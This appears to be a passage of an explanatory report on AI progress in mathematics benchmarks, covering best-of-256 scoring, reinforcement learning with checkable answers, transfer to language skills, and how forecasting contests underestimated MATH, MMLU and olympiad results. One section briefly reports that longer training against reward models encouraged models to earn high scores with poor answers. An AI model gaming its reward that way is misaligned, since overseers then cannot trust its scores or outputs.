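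Li and colleagues concluded that the model already had strong mathematical ability but applied it unreliably. Their results from further training partly support this conclusion. As they increased the practice problems to 480,000, first-try accuracy on MATH rose to 40.6%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries changed little. Training mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. On GSM8K, they estimated that its accuracy per step rose from 78.9% to 94.2%. If errors are independent, that raises the chance of getting an eight-step problem right from 15% to 62%.

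The 72.0% score overstates the model's ability because it counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct. A problem that the model solves once in 100 tries has a 92% chance of counting as solved (1 − 0.99^256 = 0.92), and one that it solves about once in 370 tries has a 50% chance. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, 256 random guesses have the same 92% chance of including it. On the AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, the chance is 23%.

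Some right answers come from wrong reasoning. A 62-billion-parameter Minerva got the right answer to 84.5% of MATH problems at least once in 256 tries. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected problems the model got right only once and judged about 30% of those solutions to be flawed. They then estimated that the model had solved more than 68% of all the problems with sound reasoning.

A best-of-256 score relies on an answer key to pick out a correct solution, which nobody has in ordinary use. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, needs no key. With 256 tries, it gave the Minerva model a score of 43.4%, about half its best-of-256 score. Li and colleagues compare their 72.0% on MATH with the 42.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, but their score uses an answer key to choose from 256 tries and GPT-4's does not.

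The two Llama figures show that the model's success rate varied widely from problem to problem. If it had a 7.9% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 256 tries. It never solved 28% of them, so its chance on those must have been close to zero.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can push past that limit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained this way solved more problems than their starting models when each got one try, but fewer when each got many. It concluded that the training selects among lines of reasoning the starting model already had. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, saw the same pattern in most of their mathematics tests with 1,024 tries, but not in a planning task that their starting model rarely solved. On that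 task, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved on the first try from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 tries from 34.0% to 51.0%.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions to 240 questions by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in the starting model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that a strategy is new, because a strategy the starting model uses 2% of the time would be missing from all 16 in 72% of cases. The dispute over whether training creates new abilities matters less for forecasting benchmark scores, because raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 90% raises the score by the same amount whether or not the ability is new.

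### Why checkable answers favor mathematics

Reinforcement learning takes a huge number of graded attempts. DeepSeek used 10,400 updates with 512 solutions each, or more than five million solutions in total. A program can easily grade that many math answers, but essays and advice need grading by people or by a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer). A reward model can give high scores to answers that aren't good, and the longer training continues, the more likely the model being trained is to find such answers. Mathematical ability should therefore improve faster than language ability as long as this kind of training is what limits both.

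DeepSeek itself expects reinforcement learning to succeed at any task with a reliable check, and it names writing as a task without one. In the final stage of its own training, which had 1,700 updates, it used rewards for human preference only in the last 400, because using them for longer encouraged this kind of cheating.

DeepSeek's results before and after it added written examples and preference rewards are also informative:

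| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MMLU | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval (preferred answers in conversation) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

Practice on checkable answers was enough for nearly all of the math score, but instruction-following and conversation needed the additional training. Factual accuracy didn't benefit from it. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that the early version of o1 had a similar weakness, with people preferring GPT-4o's answers to requests for personal writing.

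The best evidence against the argument comes from Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026). In *Where and What to Reward?*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 5,000 prompts, changing only the prompts and the reward between runs. One run used competition problems with an answer check, and another used ordinary chat requests with a reward model that had no answer key.

| Test | Before | Math with answer check | Chat with reward model |
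|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME, 2024 to 2026 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| GPQA | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training nearly matched math training on the MATH benchmark and did far better in conversation. According to an error analysis, the gains on MATH came mainly from fewer reasoning mistakes and to a small extent from better formatting. So a moderate gain in math doesn't require checking answers, and a reward model can improve language a great deal.

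However, these runs lasted only 60 rounds, compared with DeepSeek's thousands of updates, and the answer check still helped most on the AIME, the hardest test. An answer check matters most in long training, where DeepSeek found that reward models become unreliable. Yin and colleagues' result makes it less certain that language must improve slowly, but it doesn't weaken the case that mathematics can improve fast.

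### Flawed reasoning and scarce problems

A model can reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. Wei and colleagues examined 50 correct GSM8K solutions by LaMDA and found only two that had reached the answer by luck. Among Minerva's correct solutions to MATH problems, the share with flawed reasoning was under 5% at the easiest level but 30% at the hardest. Training that checks only final answers rewards these solutions too, so the training signal gets worse as problems get harder. This doesn't undermine forecasts of competition scores, which depend on the same final answers, but it limits what those scores imply about proofs, for which developers need step labels or formal checkers.

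Practice problems can also run short. When Li and colleagues went from 940 of MATH's practice problems to all 7,500, accuracy doubled from 4.2% to 8.4% and was still climbing. They then had GPT-4 Turbo write new problems with solutions. With equal numbers of problems, the synthetic ones were almost as useful as the real ones (7.9% compared with 8.4%), and accuracy was still rising at 480,000 synthetic problems. But GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than the models it helped train, so the result doesn't show whether the best model of its day could have written useful problems for itself.

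Reinforcement learning eases the shortage of good worked solutions because it needs only answers, which are far more plentiful. DeepSeek's figures imply that R1-Zero trained on about 200,000 distinct questions, including some in coding and science. In Yin and colleagues' short runs, 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain in mathematics and code. A lack of school and competition problems was therefore not much of an obstacle by 2025. But the most valuable problems in research mathematics have no known answer, so a proof checker is the only automatic source of rewards for them.

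### Does math training improve language?

If training in mathematics improved language equally, the gap between the two scores would stay the same. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems alone. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on the answers and two others to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions, one with that model's long reasoning and one without it. The language tests covered conversation about a passage, common sense about time, following instructions and recognizing made-up statements.

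| | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four math tests | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 32.3% |
| Average of four language tests | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| Gap in points (language minus math) | 18.0 | −0.6 | −28.7 | −3.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised math scores by 26 points and language scores by less than eight, which eliminated the gap between them. Imitation also closed the gap, but largely by sharply lowering language scores. Ranking the methods by the gap alone would make imitation of long reasoning look like the greatest success for mathematics, although its math score was lower than that of reinforcement learning.

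About 60% of the language gain came from the conversation test, where the starting model scored 10.0%, perhaps because it didn't answer in the expected form. Scores on the other three tests rose by four points on average, and the instruction-following score rose by less than one. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models with strong math scores and found that most had not carried their gains over to other areas. Gains carried over more often in models trained by reinforcement learning.

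The effects of these methods depend on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues trained the same Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on Huan and colleagues' set of 48,000 math problems. Reinforcement learning raised both models' math scores, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Imitation made Gemma worse at every task outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues think the solutions it imitated suited the smaller Qwen better because they came from another Qwen model. Huan and colleagues' favorable result therefore applies more to Qwen than to reinforcement learning in general.

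In Yin and colleagues' experiment, math training alone produced 45% of the improvement that chat training did on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Both tests use another model to judge which of two answers is better, so they measure preference rather than accuracy in language. The starting model had little training in conversation, so it could gain a lot just by producing orderly answers. Math training did not improve scores on GPQA, where answers are either right or wrong.

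Other experiments found modest gains outside mathematics. In *ROSS* (2026), a newer 35-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on every non-math task measured after extra math training, but its score for using tools over several turns rose only from 44.1% to 45.6%. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than imitation did, but produced limited gains in them. The form of practice may also matter. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that practiced proofs while choosing what to look up in textbooks improved by 4.5 points on questions requiring specialist knowledge. Models that practiced with fixed passages scored below the starting model on a test of searching for information.

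Training in other subjects can also improve mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four subjects separately, and each raised its MATH score by about 20 points. Logic and puzzle scores hardly improved without practice in those subjects. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles alone, which raised its ceiling on hard competition problems from 16.0% to 36.0%. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics was the hardest of four areas to improve through training in other areas, and that training on database queries lowered the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics.

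Differences between the starting models may explain the disagreement. A model that gains 20 points in mathematics from practice in any subject probably had most of that ability already, as Li and colleagues found with Llama 2, and learned only to use it more consistently. Practice in another subject can do little for a model that already uses its mathematical ability consistently or lacks it.

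## Forecasting contests on math and language benchmarks

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose research group had helped create the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, commissioned a contest to forecast scores on both. Chain-of-thought prompting and Minerva appeared while the contest was under way, so we can compare the resulting scores with the forecasts. The entrants expected the gap between mathematics and language scores to narrow by less than three points by June 2022, but it narrowed by about 30. In a larger tournament in 2022, professional forecasters and subject experts predicted scores on some of the same benchmarks. Their forecasts were also too low, in language as well as mathematics.

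### The 2021 contest

Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions, hosted the contest. Entrants predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The other two tested computer vision, one with short videos in which the model had to identify what was happening and one with pictures altered to fool the model. A MATH score counted if it came from a paper or an official company announcement and the model had not trained on the test problems. The model could write out its steps. Steinhardt would decide unclear cases.

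Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years. With 60 to 70 entrants per benchmark, each entrant's average payout was about $20 per question.

Entrants had to give a probability distribution, which states how likely each range of scores is. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the highest expected payment when they report what they believe. For a yes-or-no question, one such rule pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't, where q is the stated probability. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect 0.79 from saying 30%, 0.75 from saying 50% and 0.70 from saying 0%, so misstating the probability in either direction lowers the expected payment.

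The table gives the median forecasts for the first deadline.

| Benchmark | Best score, August 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 53.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Gap in points | 47.0 | 44.4 | 17.2 |

Both results were above the crowd's 90% intervals, the ranges it gave a 90% chance of containing the score. The two vision results were within their intervals, with the video score slightly higher than forecast (75.3% against 73.0%) and the altered-picture score lower (66.6% against 70.4%). If the intervals had been accurate and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

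The crowd expected mathematics to improve faster than language. Its median forecasts for MATH were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt, who had thought the benchmark would stay hard for much longer, found the 52% difficult to believe. The forecasts seem less bold in log-odds, where they lie close to a straight line, with the odds of a right answer roughly doubling every year from 0.07 in 2021 to 1.08 in 2025. The actual odds rose almost 14-fold in the first ten months.

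Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the day of the first deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the paper had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The first-year error is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the crowd was. The later forecasts are a fairer test, but they were also poor, since Minerva's score was already 19 points above the median forecast for 2024 and within two points of the median for 2025.

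Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. The team gave about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would exceed 50.3%, a score that a model reached in 2022.

Steinhardt thinks most machine-learning researchers would probably have guessed even lower. When his group published MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because its problems were far too hard for models. But hardly any researchers had recorded a forecast, so his view is an impression drawn from conversations. Steinhardt (2022) gave a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, on what people should and shouldn't conclude from the error.

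### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast of the best MATH score at the next deadline, June 2023, along with the reasoning behind it. He and his research group had spent an hour estimating the score in several ways and combining the estimates.

Extending the trend in a straight line gave the highest figure. The record had risen by 43.4 points since March 2021, which Steinhardt took as 2.9 points a month:

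50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%

The period was in fact nearly 16 months, so a more exact rate is 2.7 points a month, which gives 83%.

Scores on new benchmarks tend to jump at first and then rise more slowly. Steinhardt allowed for this by assuming that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier speed:

50.3 + 0.6 × 34.8 = 71.2%

Next, Steinhardt ignored the trend and added up improvements that researchers might make within a year. Minerva chose among its solutions by majority vote, and a better way of choosing could easily add 8 points. More mathematical training text might add 5, and better prompts for step-by-step solutions 3 to 5. A version of Google's PaLM trained on more text for its size might add 4, and a larger model perhaps 2. Together these add up to about 23 points. He expected only some of them to happen, but thought some might help more than he had assumed. He settled on a median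 gain of 21 points, which again put the score at 71%. He gave a one-in-four chance of a gain below 14 points and a one-in-five chance of one above 28.

Minerva's mistakes suggested that gains of this size were realistic. The group estimated that calculation errors accounted for about 30% of its wrong answers, or 15 points of accuracy, and these errors looked fairly easy to fix. The largest Minerva model could probably also solve about 80% of the problems at least once in 256 tries, so a good method for choosing among its answers could have raised its accuracy considerably.

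The record would stay the same if nobody published a better result. Steinhardt counted six major language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such releases come at random at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^−1.7, or 18%. For major papers specifically on mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives e^−1.1, or 33%. The chance of neither would be 6% if the two were independent. He doubled this to 12%, partly because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other, and partly because the makers of a new language model might not test it on MATH with all of Minerva's methods.

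He combined these estimates by judgment into a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% because forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, had a median of 74%. In his final forecast, he gave an 80% chance that the score would be between 55% and 90%.

A strict calculation would have given Steinhardt a slightly lower forecast. With a 12% chance of no gain, the overall median falls at the 43rd percentile of the gains he expected in the other 88% of cases, which is a gain of about 19 points and a score of 69%. He deliberately chose a higher figure because he had underestimated progress before.

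The result was 69.6%, which Lightman and colleagues' fine-tuned version of GPT-4 achieved using majority voting. The score was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so his forecast was slightly too optimistic, but the score was well within the range he expected.

### Which reasons held up

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) checks the reasons as well as the number. It divides the year's gain roughly as follows:

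| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions | 8 |
| A larger model than Minerva | 5 |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 4 |
| More training text overall | 2 |
| Less mathematical text in fine-tuning | −1 |

These figures are guesses, because OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4's training. They add up to 18 points, whereas the record rose by 19.3. The estimate of 8 points for fine-tuning is especially indirect. Steinhardt assigned it that much because a similar technique had raised another model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%, but Lightman and colleagues meant the step only to make solutions easier to split into lines.

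Most of the improvements on his list did happen. He had overlooked that developers usually train larger models on more text, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. GPT-4 received 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text in fine-tuning, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

Researchers also made the improvement Steinhardt had ranked first, a better way of choosing among solutions. Lightman and colleagues' verifier raised the score to 78.2%, but the result did not qualify because they had trained the verifier partly on MATH test problems. If it had qualified, the result would have been five points above Steinhardt's median instead of three below. His forecast was good in either case, but we shouldn't give much weight to how close it was.

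Steinhardt's MMLU forecast started from two existing models. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5% but scored only 54.9% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75.0%. A single model with the strengths of both would score

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

Other likely improvements would raise this to about 79%. A separate estimate used the trend in the record, which had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. A year at three quarters of that rate would add 10.8 points, for a total of 85%. Steinhardt's final median forecast was 82%.

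The 85% estimate counts some progress twice. It adds a full year's gain to 74.2%, a score no model had yet achieved, even though reaching that score would have been part of the year's progress. Adding the gain to the highest score actually achieved gives 78%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, so the double counting made the forecast more accurate.

Steinhardt was right that most of the gain would come from general improvement in language models, though scale helped somewhat more than he expected. GPT-4 reached its score with five worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning for the test or writing out its steps. In the first step of his forecast, Steinhardt calculated that training a model on mathematical text could add almost seven points to its overall MMLU score, which gives an idea of how much the technical subjects matter to the benchmark.

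### Comparing the forecasters

The table compares the median forecasts for June 2023.

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% | 8.4 |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% | 9 |
| Metaculus crowd, last forecast | 76.3% | 86.6% | 10.3 |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% | 16.8 |

All of these forecasts predicted that the gap would shrink to about half the size it turned out to be. In the first year, the Hypermind crowd had greatly underestimated how quickly mathematics would catch up, but in the second year everyone overestimated it, for different reasons. The Hypermind crowd's forecasts were too low on both benchmarks and missed by more on MMLU, while Steinhardt's were too low on MMLU and too high on MATH.

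The Metaculus crowd's last forecast for *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was almost perfect, but it almost certainly came after OpenAI published GPT-4's score in March 2023. The crowd's last forecast for *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* is more informative. The median had risen from 74% to 76.3%, further from the eventual result, which was just below the crowd's interquartile range (70.7% to 79.5%). GPT-4's release may have led forecasters to expect a higher MATH score than any eligible paper reported in time.

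Steinhardt ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself and Hypermind last. He faulted Hypermind mainly for its MMLU forecast of 72.5%, because combining two existing models already gave 74.2%. The Hypermind entrants could also have read his published reasoning, since their deadline was in mid-August. He thought they did better than he did on MATH, because their range was narrower and still contained the result.

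In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cited this ranking when it recommended tracking which types of forecaster are most accurate on near-term questions and using that record to weight their long-term forecasts. Tracking them is sensible, but Steinhardt's ranking rests on one year's results for two benchmarks, and both results came from versions of the same model. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how much weight anyone's forecast for 2040 should get.

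### The gap from 2021 to 2025

The record scores show the gap over time. The first three rows come from the contest. In the last row, the MATH score is the one used to resolve a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), on January 1, 2025, and it equals the score OpenAI reported for o1. The MMLU score is from o1's early version.

| Date | MMLU | MATH | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
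|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 53.9% | 6.9% | 47.0 | 2.76 |
| June 2022 | 67.5% | 50.3% | 17.2 | 0.72 |
| June 2023 | 86.4% | 69.6% | 16.8 | 1.02 |
| End of 2024 | 92.3% | 94.8% | −2.5 | −0.42 |

Points and log-odds show the same trend in the first year but different trends in the second. Between June 2022 and June 2023, MMLU rose by 18.9 points and MATH by 19.3, so the gap in points shrank very slightly. But MMLU started higher, where each point removes a larger share of the remaining errors. Its error rate fell from 32.5% to 13.6%, a reduction of 58%, while MATH's fell from 49.7% to 30.4%, a reduction of 39%. The odds of a right answer tripled on MMLU and grew 2.3-fold on MATH. In mid-2023, mathematics therefore appeared to have stopped catching up when measured in points, but to be falling behind again when measured in log-odds.

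The gap widened in log-odds, from 0.72 to 1.02, only because the eligibility rule excluded the verifier's 78.2%. If that result had counted, the gap in June 2023 would have been 8.2 points, or 0.57 in log-odds, and it would have narrowed on both measures. The increase is therefore weak evidence that language pulled further ahead of math that year.

More than half of the first year's narrowing in points came from giving the math model more attempts. Minerva scored 50.3% by majority voting among many solutions, while Chinchilla gave one answer per question on MMLU. If Minerva had also given one answer per question, the gap in June 2022 would have been 33.9 points, or 1.41 in log-odds. Forecasters predicting the record still had to allow for majority voting, because the rules permitted it.

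Counting scores achieved with computer tools would have changed the series again. In August 2023, after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH. Readers of Steinhardt's article disagreed about whether such scores should count. One objected that students take these contests without calculators, and that a short program can solve many AIME problems by trying all 1,000 possible answers. Another replied that the distinction is artificial because a model and its calculator run on the same hardware.

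By the end of 2024, mathematics was ahead on both measures, which even the better forecasters had not expected. In July 2022, the Metaculus median forecasts for June 2025 were 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU. The MMLU forecast was close to the early o1's score, but the MATH forecast was too low. The Hypermind crowd's original MATH forecast of 52% for June 2025 was more than 40 points too low.

The series can't usefully go much further. DeepSeek-R1 soon solved 97.3% of a sample of MATH problems, and by the time Metaculus closed its question on the MATH record (2022) to new forecasts in June 2025, the crowd expected scores in the high nineties. Vals AI, which publishes tests of language models, has archived its MATH benchmark, noting that the top models solve over 90% of the problems and may have seen some of them in training.

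Errors in the answer keys could explain the 2.5-point lead for mathematics at the end of 2024, but the gap's fall from 47 points to roughly zero is too large for them to explain.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, ran a much larger tournament from June to October 2022. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and 89 experts. Most questions were about threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but some were about AI benchmarks. Participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

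By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
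| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are best read as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. An unbiased forecaster would give such outcomes 50% on average, with some well above and some well below. All eight figures are below 50%, and the superforecasters' are all about 20% or lower.

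Both groups underestimated AI progress in language as well as mathematics. The superforecasters gave the MMLU score an even lower probability than the MATH score, and the experts gave the two about equally low probabilities. In mathematics, only the olympiad result was especially surprising. QuALITY, the purest language test of the four, surprised both groups least, but models still scored slightly above the experts' median forecast. The participants' main error was therefore underestimating language models in general.

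These four errors aren't independent, because the same few models set the records on several benchmarks. A forecaster who underestimated those models would have been wrong on all of those benchmarks at once.

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were much worse than their final ones. They initially gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they submitted those forecasts. Steinhardt suspects that they had missed the news or run out of time. The experts' median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as his own 80.7%, but his forecast covered a wider range. He gave a 5% chance to a score above 97.5%, while the experts gave the same chance to a score above 95%.

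Superforecasters had given the 2024 MATH and MMLU scores a 5% chance of exceeding certain levels. A year later, the Metaculus crowd put the chances at 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. For the levels to which experts had given a 5% chance, the crowd's estimates were 15% and 30%. By this measure, both groups had been further off on MMLU than on MATH.

The experts' advantage was limited to AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, but it still didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

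The simple formulas did well in the tournament largely because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so their success doesn't mean they would have predicted scores on MATH. In early June 2022, both formulas would have kept the MATH record near 7%. A month later, the first would have kept it at 50.3%, and the second, using Steinhardt's rate of 2.9 points a month, would have had it reach 100% by the end of 2023.

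### Why the forecasts were too low

Weak incentives probably explain some of the forecasting error, since $20 is little pay for the effort of studying an unfamiliar benchmark. Steinhardt had expected AI experts to do worse than general forecasters, based on what he had heard them say in casual conversation, but they did better when they made formal predictions with some reward for accuracy. Low pay can't explain all of the error, though, because Samotsvety was well paid and still put its median for 2026 below the score that Minerva reached in 2022.

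Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution an entrant could submit. This made the crowd look more certain than it was and may have turned a near miss on MMLU into a clear one. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have been inside his 90% interval if the software had allowed a wider one. He thought the MATH result would very likely still have been outside his range. The limit also can't explain why the median MATH forecast was 12.7%. Samotsvety used different software that had no such limit.

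Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number just seen, fits the Hypermind forecasts better. In a comment on Steinhardt's article, a participant in both contests pointed out that Hypermind displayed the current record next to the question, and guessed that this lowered the forecasts of poorly informed entrants. The MMLU forecasts fit this explanation, since the crowd predicted a gain of 3.2 points for the first deadline and, after the record had risen by 13.6 points, a gain of only 5.0 for the second. However, nobody tested the same question without displaying the current record, and the crowd's MATH forecast of July 2022 was almost 14 points above the record.

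Lack of data was a larger problem for MATH. In the summer of 2021, forecasters had scores only from GPT-2 and GPT-3, all under 7%, and no results from chain-of-thought prompting or majority voting. They could still have looked at other benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year, almost exactly the jump that MATH later made. Models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE in about a year and a half. LAMBADA is an example chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't prove that forecasters should have expected 50% on MATH, but it suggests they should have given such a jump more than a tiny chance.

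Scarce data justifies a wide range of forecasts, but alone it would produce errors in both directions, and most of the errors on language-model benchmarks were underestimates. Lifland attributes this to underestimating how many easy improvements remained and how many researchers would start looking for them after GPT-3. Later forecasts fit his explanation. Once the Minerva paper had shown what written steps, mathematical text and voting could do, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd could list the next improvements and estimate their size, and their forecasts for 2023 were reasonably accurate.

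Results from an earlier Metaculus tournament suggest that forecasters have trouble with benchmarks in particular. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They were no less accurate on questions about two years ahead than on those less than a year ahead. None of the biggest misses seemed to result from a paper published at the last moment, unlike the miss on MATH in 2022.

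The superforecasters may have done poorly on AI because they learned their skill in traditional contests, which concentrate on geopolitics. Geopolitical situations usually change slowly, and history offers many similar cases. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The benchmark questions covered only a few years, but language models changed so much in that time that past cases were of limited help.

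More recent forecasts of AI's performance in mathematics have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult problems, was 40% by the end of 2025. The result was 40.7%. The survey's participants underestimated the result on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points.

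## Olympiad and research mathematics: forecasts and results

MATH stopped being a useful test around the end of 2024, when the best models solved nearly all of it. The remaining forecasts were about harder mathematics: the International Mathematical Olympiad, benchmarks written by research mathematicians, and famous open problems. Forecasters gave low odds to an olympiad gold medal by 2025. In November 2026, a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, they still didn't expect a proof until 2035. However, their one-year forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was almost exact.

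### Olympiad gold

At the olympiad, some of the world's best high-school students attempt six problems. Each requires a proof worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Metaculus asked forecasters when an AI would first win a gold medal.

In late 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, publicly disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden leaps were more likely, and they wanted a near-term question on which they differed. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would do it by the 2025 olympiad, and Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that the ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano recorded both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

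In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI reported that its general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Few mathematicians had expected such results so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is only weak evidence about who was right about AI in general. He had thought the event about twice as likely as Christiano had, so its occurrence should roughly double the odds in favor of his view. Someone who considered both views equally plausible beforehand would now give Yudkowsky's about 67%. The scores rose evenly. Google DeepMind's system earned 28 points in 2024, though it took up to three days per problem and people translated the questions into formal notation. The best systems earned 35 in 2025. AFP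 reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores in July 2026. Gold came earlier than Christiano expected, but the scores look more like the steady progress he predicted than a sudden leap.

The result is stronger evidence against forecasters who had thought gold nearly impossible, such as the superforecasters who in 2022 gave it a 2.3% chance. It did not settle whether AI could do research, because olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, as Quanta Magazine pointed out.

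### FrontierMath and the 2025 survey

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians, covering the main branches of modern mathematics. Each problem has a definite answer, often a large number, that a program can check. A model is very unlikely to guess the answer, but it can reach it without a sound proof. The first three tiers range from advanced undergraduate to research-level problems, and Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, later added a harder fourth tier.

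OpenAI paid for the creation of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the problem writers did not know this, and that Epoch AI announced the partnership only when OpenAI was about to present its o3 model. The model then raised the best score from 2% to 24%. This first big jump came from the benchmark's sponsor, which is a reason to give more weight to later scores from other companies' models.

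The table compares the FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 with three other forecasts from the survey that Epoch AI reviewed. The starting scores for FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Verified are o3's.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
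| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

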